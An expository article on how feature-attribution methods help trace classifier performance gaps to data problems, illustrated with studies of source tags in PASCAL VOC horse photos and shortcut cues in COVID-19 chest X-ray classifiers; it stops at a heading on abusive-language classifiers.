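# Using explanation methods to find the data problems behind differences in classifier performance

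## Performance gaps, data problems and the tools used to connect them

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or subscribers into "will cancel" or "will stay". Developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure fits the sorting rule to them. The resulting classifiers often perform unevenly. A program that works well at the hospital that supplied its training data may do much worse at another hospital, a year later, or on children, and the people responsible for it then have to find out why. Sometimes the cause is in the data, such as wrong labels, a column whose meaning changed, or a printed mark on the image that reveals the answer.

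Explanation methods are one way to look for the data problem behind a performance gap. The most common kind, feature attribution, scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. If the high scores on an X-ray fall on a hospital's printed tag and the lungs get almost none, something is clearly odd. But attributions alone can't establish whether the tag also explains why accuracy differs between two hospitals, which requires other evidence.

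### Classifiers, loss and performance gaps

In the notation of Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the training data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input made up of features and $y_i$ is its label. The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the total loss small:

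$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss $L$ is a penalty for a bad answer. For a classifier that gives probability $p$ to the correct class, a common choice is $-\log p$, which is zero when the classifier is certain and right and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. After training, developers run the classifier on held-out examples and compute a performance measure such as accuracy, the share of examples it gets right.

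A performance gap is a difference in such a measure between two sites, two periods, two groups or two models. Gaps between sites are common in the medical literature. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a model that outlines lesions in the brain's white matter and underperforms at a new hospital. Different scanners, inconsistent marking of lesions by the hospital's radiologists, or patients who differ from the earlier ones could each produce the same drop in performance.

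Performance gaps between periods are a problem for anyone who keeps a model running for long, and they can combine with gaps between groups. An average over everybody can hide a decline in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a statistical procedure for finding subgroups in which performance has fallen by an unacceptable amount over time.

The more accurate of two models on test data can be the worse one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two classifiers that separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The one with the higher accuracy on held-out messages was much worse, because it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

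### What can open a gap

Six causes account for most of the cases that later sections take up. The examples in this table are invented, but ordinary.

| Cause | Example | Data problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | One hospital prints a tag on its X-rays and treats the sickest patients, so the tag goes with the disease | Yes |
| Label error | The record says "no pneumonia" for a patient who had it | Yes |
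| Changed field definition | A billing system starts filing direct debits under the code for card payments | Yes |
| Too few examples of a group | The training set holds 20,000 adults and 300 children | Depends on what the collection was for |
| Harder task in one group | Old scars hide new disease on the X-rays of some elderly patients | No |
| Real change in the world | Subscribers lose interest in a service and cancel more often | No |

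Here, a data problem is a defect in how the data were collected, recorded or labelled. Scarred lungs and bored subscribers are not data problems, and cleaning the data will not remove them. The shortage of children is a borderline case. All 300 records may be correct, but the collection is still inadequate if the hospital plans to use the model on children. The hospital would then need to collect more data rather than correct the existing records.

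A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such cues to two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier can often identify them from the background. Others come from sampling, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature. The signature is an artefact and a flaw in the collection. The water backgrounds accurately reflect where waterbirds live, but a classifier that depends on them will still fail on a duck in a meadow. Relevance also depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the right thing to look at.

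Label errors in the training data cause the classifier to learn a wrong association, while those in the test data distort only its measured performance. A site with carelessly labeled test data therefore appears to have a worse model.

A recording fault and a real change are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the data can look the same either way. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will not renew, based partly on their recent listening activity. If recorded activity drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, a join may have failed, so that the program which matches users to their listening records no longer finds some of those records and fills in zeros. In that case, people are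 listening as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

A small experiment by the same researchers shows how much this matters. They simulated both situations and used two methods to estimate the model's current F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses) without current labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed and reweights old labelled customers to resemble the present ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the way data is recorded has changed and transfers old labels to matching new records.

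| What really happened | Error if one assumes no drop in performance | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well where its assumption held. Where the assumption failed, the estimate was worse than doing nothing.

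The example also blurs the distinction between two terms used in later sections. A covariate shift is a change in how common different inputs are, and an outcome shift is a change in how labels depend on inputs. After a failed join, the users with zero recorded activity include many keen listeners, so the link between recorded activity and cancellation weakens. This is an outcome shift in the recorded data, even though the listeners' habits have not changed.

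### How attribution methods compute their scores

An attribution method takes a model $f$ and one input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$. For an image, software usually draws these numbers as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey dozens of methods and conclude that each depends on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with. Five methods recur in the studies of data problems.

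The simplest attribution method is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes with small changes in feature $i$. It can miss an important feature where the model's output has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example in which $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no importance, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

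Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input. If $g_i(t)$ is the slope for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, the score is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

In the one-feature example, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

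The choice of baseline can change which features integrated gradients credits. Consider $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), a case that Sarpong and Commey use. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns one half to each feature, but with the baseline (1, 0) it assigns zero to the first and one to the second. If $x_1$ represents a hospital's tag in an image and the baseline image also carries the tag, the tag therefore scores zero, even though removing it from the input would reduce the output to zero.

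Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through a neural network. It starts with the output score and shares it out, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs, as the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes. Under the basic rule each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

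Here $R$ is the relevance of a neuron, $x_i$ its activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. If a neuron with relevance 6 received 2 from one neighbour and 1 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares to current at a junction of wires.

LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in the newsgroup paper, does not need access to the model's internals. To explain the classification of one message, it makes many copies with words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each. It weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a chosen width, so closer copies count more. It then fits a linear model that uses a limited number of words to the classifier's outputs, and each word's coefficient is its score.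 For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

SHAP, finally, borrows from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who jointly produce the prediction, and divide the credit by the rule that Lloyd Shapley worked out for cooperative games. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

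$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. So the value is the average of what the feature adds, over all orders of joining.

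With two features there are only two orders. Suppose a model reads an X-ray through feature 1, the presence of a hospital tag, and feature 2, a shadow on the lung. For one patient who has both, let the expected probability of pneumonia be as follows:

| Features known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Tag only | 0.40 |
| Shadow only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the tag is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If it is added after the shadow, it raises the prediction by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The shadow raises the prediction by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added after the tag, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between the average prediction of 0.10 and this patient's 0.80.

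The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so most software estimates Shapley values from samples. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values when given the right weights. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to compute them exactly for models built from decision trees.

These methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. The differences are considerable on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below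 0.5.

Some explanation methods score things other than input features. Training-data attribution scores the training examples, and concept-based methods score concepts such as "striped". The Shapley rule can also divide a performance gap among its possible causes.

### From a score to a diagnosis

Suppose the X-ray classifier has an accuracy of 92% at hospital A, which supplied the training data, and 80% at hospital B. A saliency map lights up on hospital A's tag. To conclude that the tag is a data problem and that it caused the gap, an investigator has to establish four things:

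1. The model uses feature F, here the tag.
2. F is defective, or goes with the label by accident.
3. F differs between the two sides of the comparison.
4. Correcting F narrows the gap.

Attribution bears directly on only one claim in the list, that the model uses the tag. Even for that claim, the answer depends on how absent features are treated. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, in a dataset where $x_2$ is always equal to $x_1$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. Under this definition the two features split the credit equally, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the model appears to use $x_2$. Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation that fills in absent features as if they were independent, which gives $x_2$ zero credit. The approximation is therefore the better guide to what a model uses, but it feeds the model combinations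 of values that never occur in reality, and the model's output on those may mean little.

Whether F is defective depends on the data, and a high score is not enough to show it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with suppressor variables. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and has nothing to do with age, but blood pressure also rises with age. A good model will use age to subtract its effect from the blood pressure reading. In the paper's simplest example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where the target $Y$ and the nuisance $X_2$ are independent. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ perfectly. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP approximation scores a feature by its weight times its distance from the mean, so $X_2$ gets a nonzero score for nearly every input even though it contains no information about $Y$ by itself. Other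 methods have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores of many popular methods on a similar two-feature problem and finds that most give the unrelated feature some importance.

The age column is sound, and the model's use of it keeps the age difference from harming performance. Somebody who saw a large score on age might well wrongly suspect a flaw in the data, especially if hospital B has older patients.

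Haufe and colleagues infer that current attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose data problems. That goes a little far for cases in which a method gives high scores to an obviously irrelevant feature. Ribeiro and colleagues did not need a theory of suppressors to see that "Posting" has no bearing on atheism. Attribution led them to the word, but their decisive evidence came from counting it in the dataset. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism class.

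Checking the claim that F differs between the two sides also means looking at the data, this time from both sides. If hospital B printed the same tag for the same kinds of patients, the shortcut would work there too and could not explain the gap. Any difference found still has to be interpreted. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a procedure for tracing a shift in a deployed system to the features where it arises. If the procedure traces the shift to user activity, the cause may be a fault in the data pipeline, a change in the program's logic or a natural change in behaviour, and people have to investigate by hand.

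We can show that the model uses a feature, that the feature is faulty and that the fault is worse on one side of the comparison, and still not know how much the fault affects performance. Leest and colleagues observe that a failed join can empty a whole group of columns and do little damage, while a short delay in updating a single feature can do a lot. Ordinary attribution does not measure this damage, because it divides up a prediction, and a feature can push predictions up and down without making them less accurate. Loss attribution comes closer because it divides up the model's error, and the tree method of Lundberg, Erion and colleagues offers it as an option.

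### Intervention tests

An intervention test supplies what is missing: one changes the suspected cause, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the prediction or the performance gap changes as expected. Leest and colleagues have given it a formal version for models in use, which they call repair gain:

$$\tau_j = V(G_E,\, M_E[j \leftarrow R]) - V(G_E,\, M_E)$$

$V$ is performance, $G_E$ is the current population, and $M_E$ is the current state of the recording process with all its faults. The expression in brackets means that only fault $j$ has returned to its condition in an earlier reference period $R$. The repair gain is therefore the performance with that one fault repaired today, minus the actual performance today. It is important to hold the population at its current state because the same fault may damage performance for one mix of customers but not for another. If performance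 on the other side of the comparison does not change, the gap would narrow by the repair gain.

Current labels are often missing, because it takes weeks to learn who cancelled. The researchers therefore run the test on older records with known outcomes. If a customer's age is missing in 60% of current records, they blank out age in the old records at the same rate, fill in the missing values as the live system does, reweight the customers to match the current mix, and measure performance with and without the fault. They tried this on twelve public datasets and three time-ordered prediction tasks, inserting the faults themselves so that they knew the true effect. Treating population change and recording faults separately generally improved the estimates. In the main experiments, though, they assumed that each fault had already been identified. The test measures the effect of a suspected fault,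 but someone still has to identify the fault to test, and an attribution may help with that.

An intervention test is more informative when it corrects a faulty value than when it deletes the feature. Blacking out part of an image produces something unlike any training image, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop for that reason alone. Deletion also misleads when the feature is a suppressor. Removing age from the blood pressure model lowers its performance, an effect Haufe and colleagues point out in their own examples, but the drop doesn't show whether the age column was faulty.

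It also matters which hospital's accuracy changes when the gap shrinks. In the earlier example, accuracy was 92% at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. Suppose the investigator replaces the tag with a plausible patch of background in every image, and accuracy falls to 85% at hospital A and rises to 81% at hospital B. The gap has shrunk from 12 points to 4, so the tag accounts for most of it. But patients at hospital B have gained almost nothing, because the tag had mainly inflated hospital A's accuracy. The remaining 4 points are still unexplained.

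Editing the test images in this way shows only that the finished model depends on the tag. To show that the tagged training images caused this dependence, one has to clean the training data, train a new model and compare the gaps again. Retraining is also the only way to test a suspected label error in the training data, because a wrong training label is not part of any test input and cannot be edited there. But retraining is slower than editing test images, and it adds some chance variation because two training runs on identical data rarely give identical models. If a gap narrows by a point after one retraining, the change may be due to chance.

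## Investigations that found artefacts in image and text datasets

The best-known diagnosis of an artefact in a real dataset began without any visible performance gap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers had used as a benchmark for years. On horses the two models were almost level. One reached an average precision of 80.45 and the other 81.60, on a scale where 100 means that every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions.)

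### The source tag on the horse photographs

The model with the slightly lower score was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It describes small patches of an image by their edges, summarises these descriptions for the whole image and for seven sub-areas, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other model was a deep neural network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, before the researchers adapted it to the PASCAL classes.

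Lapuschkin and colleagues computed relevance maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation. For the neural network, the relevance fell on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector model, most of it fell on the lower left corner of some photographs, which contained a small line of text naming the picture's source. The researchers found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset, all from the same horse-themed picture library. The tags were in both the training and test images, so the problem could not be detected from the test score.

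Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector model from classifying it as a horse but hardly changed the neural network's output. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector model classify the car as a horse.

They also split the horse photographs in the test set into tagged and untagged groups. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the neural network. The tag may also have hidden a performance gap between the two models. The Fisher vector model trailed the neural network by only about one point on horses, compared with 12 points averaged over all twenty classes (59.99 against 72.12).

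The heat maps for boats also looked suspicious. The Fisher vector model classified boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it predicted "aeroplane" when given a shipwreck on dry land. As with the waterbirds, this is a shortcut but hardly a defect in the data. The heat maps for boats and horses look similar, with the relevance away from the object, so someone had to examine the photographs and use background knowledge to tell that the horse cue was an accident of data collection while the boat cue reflected where boats are usually found.

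Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the Fisher vector design encouraged that model to depend on the tag, because each sub-area of the picture gets its own set of numbers and the classifier can put a large weight on whichever area best predicts the label. They suggest that the tag was less useful to the neural network, which did not depend on it, because the network had already learned from ImageNet classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

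### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Few people will look through thousands of heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples of each. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink every map to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell.
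3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for clusters in the resulting network.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the network to see how many well-separated clusters there are, and show those clusters to a person.

The last two steps use a standard technique called spectral clustering. Let $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $i$ is among the nearest neighbours of map $j$ or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries count each map's links. The graph Laplacian is

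$$L = D - W$$

and the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of completely separate clusters. Suppose there are six maps, three with relevance on a tag and three with relevance on a horse, and that each map has links only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros mean two clusters, and the jump from 0 to 3 is the eigengap. If one link connects the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Strictly speaking there is now only one cluster, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue still reveals the two groups. Real data nearly always look like this second case, which is why the analyst looks for a jump instead of counting zeros. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

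The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps jumped after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies: a horse with a rider, a source tag on upright photographs, a source tag on wide photographs, and hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. Clustering the photographs themselves in the same way gave a single dense group. The tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the relevance maps.

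SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software made each photograph square by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, those pixels are mostly plain blue sky. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class showed large gaps, and one cluster consisted of heat maps with relevance on this padding. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all twenty classes by eye without noticing the shortcut. When they padded the photographs differently, the network's output changed strongly.

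The software that prepared the images added the padding to the PASCAL VOC photographs, so an audit of the originals would not have found it.

SpRAy groups attribution maps mainly by where the relevance lies, so an artefact that appears in a different place on each image could be harder to find. A person must also decide whether a cluster is a problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) objects that SpRAy includes no statistical test for the dataset as a whole, and that most other analyses of attribution maps go image by image and also lack one. It proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by their importance to each model, and using permutation tests to compare the rankings between models. This would help to distinguish a stable pattern from a few striking images, but a person would still have to work out what the suspicious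 block contains.

### COVID-19 radiographs from separate sources

Hospital X-rays give classifiers more opportunities to use this kind of shortcut because hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a classifier on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems separately, and 0.815 at a third.

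The pooled figure was so high because a model can raise its score a lot just by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every patient by the average pneumonia rate of their hospital system reached 0.861.

The early COVID-19 datasets took this to the extreme. Researchers who needed X-rays quickly often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another, so that anything that identified the source also gave away the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what classifiers learn from such data. They built two datasets from four public repositories:

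| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 radiographs of 262 patients, collected from publications and websites | 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 radiographs of 1,015 patients from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 radiographs of 63,939 patients at one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I imitates the data behind the published COVID-19 classifiers. Dataset II was supposed to be better because both halves came from the same region and research team.

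The researchers trained the same type of neural network that several of the published systems used, then tested each model on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. A model trained on Dataset I performed very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. To their surprise, models trained on Dataset II also performed well on their own data and poorly on Dataset I. The region was the same, but the differences in hospitals and years were apparently enough to cause the poor performance.

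The researchers also tested explanations for the drop other than shortcuts. To check whether the network was so flexible that it had memorised irrelevant detail, they trained a smaller network and a logistic regression, but the gap did not shrink. To check whether the drop came from training the network to predict fourteen other findings along with COVID-19, they trained a version that predicted a single label, and it did no better.

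Another possible explanation was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific publications tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. A model could therefore have learned the real signs of COVID-19 and still failed on the Spanish images. To test this, the researchers relabelled those images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The performance gap remained, so they concluded that spurious correlations were the best remaining explanation. The strength of this argument by elimination depends on which alternatives they considered, but they did test the most obvious problem with the labels.

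To find out which cues the models used, DeGrave and colleagues next drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. Their baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. To check that this choice did not affect the maps much, they redrew some of them with baselines from the other dataset and got similar results.

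Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the small letters that label the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or arrows that authors had drawn for publication. Except for the lungs, radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

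Saliency maps cover only the images given to the model. To get a broader list of differences, the researchers trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. One network translated the image, a second translated the result back, and a penalty on any mismatch with the original discouraged them from producing an image of a different patient. Two more networks assessed whether their outputs looked real. The translations changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as expected if the images contain real signs of disease, but they also added and removed laterality markers and altered the borders of the images.

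These generative networks learned from the data alone, without the classifiers, so they reveal how the positive and negative images differ. To test whether the classifiers used these differences, the researchers ran them on the translated images. The classifiers reliably assigned the images to the opposite class, so they depended on something that the translation had changed. Because the translation changed both the markers and the lungs, the test cannot show whether the classifiers relied on one or both.

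To measure the effect of laterality markers, the researchers swapped them by hand between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray and recorded how the model's output changed for each image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the pair whose results they report, swapping the markers lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million.

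Each p-value is $p = (r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of random patches and $r$ is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image $p$ is 1/1001, so no random patch had a larger effect. For the negative image it is 5/1001, so four patches did. Unless those four overlapped with the marker, the image contained other cues at least as strong. One possible cue is the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than all but four of the random patches.

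Results from a single trained network could be a fluke. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team created and audited hundreds of models. They did this partly because published studies usually provided training instructions instead of the trained model, and the same instructions can produce different models.

DeGrave and colleagues gave strong evidence for most of what a diagnosis needs, namely that the models used the markers, that the markers had nothing to do with the disease, and that they differed between the sources. They did not retrain a model on images without markers and measure the gap again, so they did not show how much of the lost performance the markers accounted for.

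### Removing the visible artefacts

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, came closer to that test. They used COVIDxB8, a version of the COVIDx collection that combines six online repositories, and BIMCV, a set of Spanish X-rays whose positive and negative images came from a single databank. They also swapped classes between the two, making one dataset with BIMCV positives and COVIDxB8 negatives and another with the reverse.

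The results below are for VGG19, one of the five networks. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of positive patients that the model classifies as positive.

| Training data | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDxB8 | COVIDxB8 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| COVIDxB8 | BIMCV | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| COVIDx positives, Spanish negatives | Same sources | 1.00 | 0.94 |
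| COVIDx positives, Spanish negatives | Spanish positives, COVIDx negatives | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| COVIDxB8, lungs only | COVIDxB8, lungs only | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| COVIDxB8, lungs only | BIMCV, lungs only | 0.61 | 0.43 |

When the sources were reversed, the model missed 95% of the positive patients because it had learned to recognise where the images came from. A model that had learned nothing useful would have been right about half the time on these balanced test sets.

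Dhont and colleagues also drew saliency maps. As in the earlier study, the most important regions often lay outside the lungs and included places where text or symbols can appear. To try to fix this, they set all pixels outside the lungs to zero in both the training and test images, then trained the networks again. The last two rows show that this helped little, as the networks still did very well on images from the sources they were trained on and badly on images from the others.

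So the maps had highlighted a real weakness, but removing it did not close the gap. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, even though they had standardised the images beforehand. The outline of the lungs was still visible, so differences in how patients were positioned may also have contributed. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in recordings of patients' speech, cites the opposite experiment on chest X-rays, in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 models. It seems that information about the source was available nearly everywhere in the image, and a network deprived of one cue could use another.

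In the same study, saliency maps for the networks trained on the single-source Spanish data also highlighted areas outside the lungs. Yet these networks' performance was mediocre on both datasets and stayed fairly stable from one to the other. Someone relying on the maps alone would have wrongly predicted that performance would collapse on the other dataset.

### Contrast and sharpness

A difference in contrast affects every pixel, including those in the lungs. If a model relies on this difference, its saliency map may well highlight the lungs and so look just like the map of a model that has learned to recognise the disease. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) therefore test the dataset directly, before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

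Their tools, which they called shortcut detectives, are classifiers trained to recognise only contrast or only sharpness. For contrast, they took 46,894 X-rays of patients with no abnormal findings, split them at random into two equal halves, and altered the contrast of one half. Since none of the patients had abnormal findings, a network that learned to separate the halves could only have learned the contrast. They trained another set of networks for sharpness in the same way.

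Before using a detective, they gave it two tests. The first used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months, so a detective should not be able to tell them apart, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second test, they deliberately altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, and the detectives separated the classes perfectly.

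On COVIDx, the sharpness detective reached an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81, so a network that had never seen a case of COVID-19 could separate the positive from the negative images fairly well. On three other collections, which medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Some of these differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, but they are about as close to 0.5 as the results on the Henry Ford data, which the researchers treat as clean.

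They then trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford data, which are of similar size, and compared their AUCs:

| Training data | Own test set | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (many US sites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with a perfect score on test data from its own source is close to useless on data from other sources, while the model with a modest score maintains its performance. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) had already found the same pattern with three published COVID-19 systems, which had AUCs above 0.93 for every class on COVIDx test images but performed far worse on data from hospitals in Leeds.

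The whole difference cannot be attributed to contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx and the Henry Ford data also differ in markers, patients and labels. Zhang and colleagues did not equalise the contrast and retrain, and they leave methods for removing such shortcuts to future research. Their detectives also find only shortcuts that someone has already suspected. Saliency maps can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, which is the main reason to keep using them.

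### Shortcuts that survive an external test

A model that performs well at a new hospital may still rely on a shortcut, because a shortcut hurts performance only where it is no longer associated with the disease. If sicker patients everywhere are X-rayed in bed, a model can use the signs of a bedside X-ray at every hospital and its score will hardly drop.

DeGrave and colleagues found that a COVID-19 classifier could rely on features other than signs of the disease and still perform well on images from new hospitals. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, and both kinds of network worked well on new hospitals' images. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a classifier could gain from recognising men in both. The patient's position also differed between positive and negative images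 in a similar way in Datasets I and II.

They conclude from this that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, since half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also work there. The second point has weaker support. The shoulder experiment shows that the models did use patient position, but for sex, the researchers showed only that a network could use it.

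Another example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A drain on an X-ray often means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a pneumothorax classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. It did better on images with drains in both of the study's hospital collections, so comparing the two hospitals would have missed the problem. The classifier performs worse than its overall AUC on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

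This method needs only a label for the suspected cue, not a heat map, but the subsets may differ in other ways. For example, patients with drains may have larger and more obvious collapses. Lapuschkin and colleagues had the same difficulty when their neural network's performance on horses varied with the presence of a hurdle. The relevance maps showed that the network was responding to the horse and rider in mid-jump, not to the hurdle, as the performance figures alone might have suggested.

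### Comparing classifiers of abusive language

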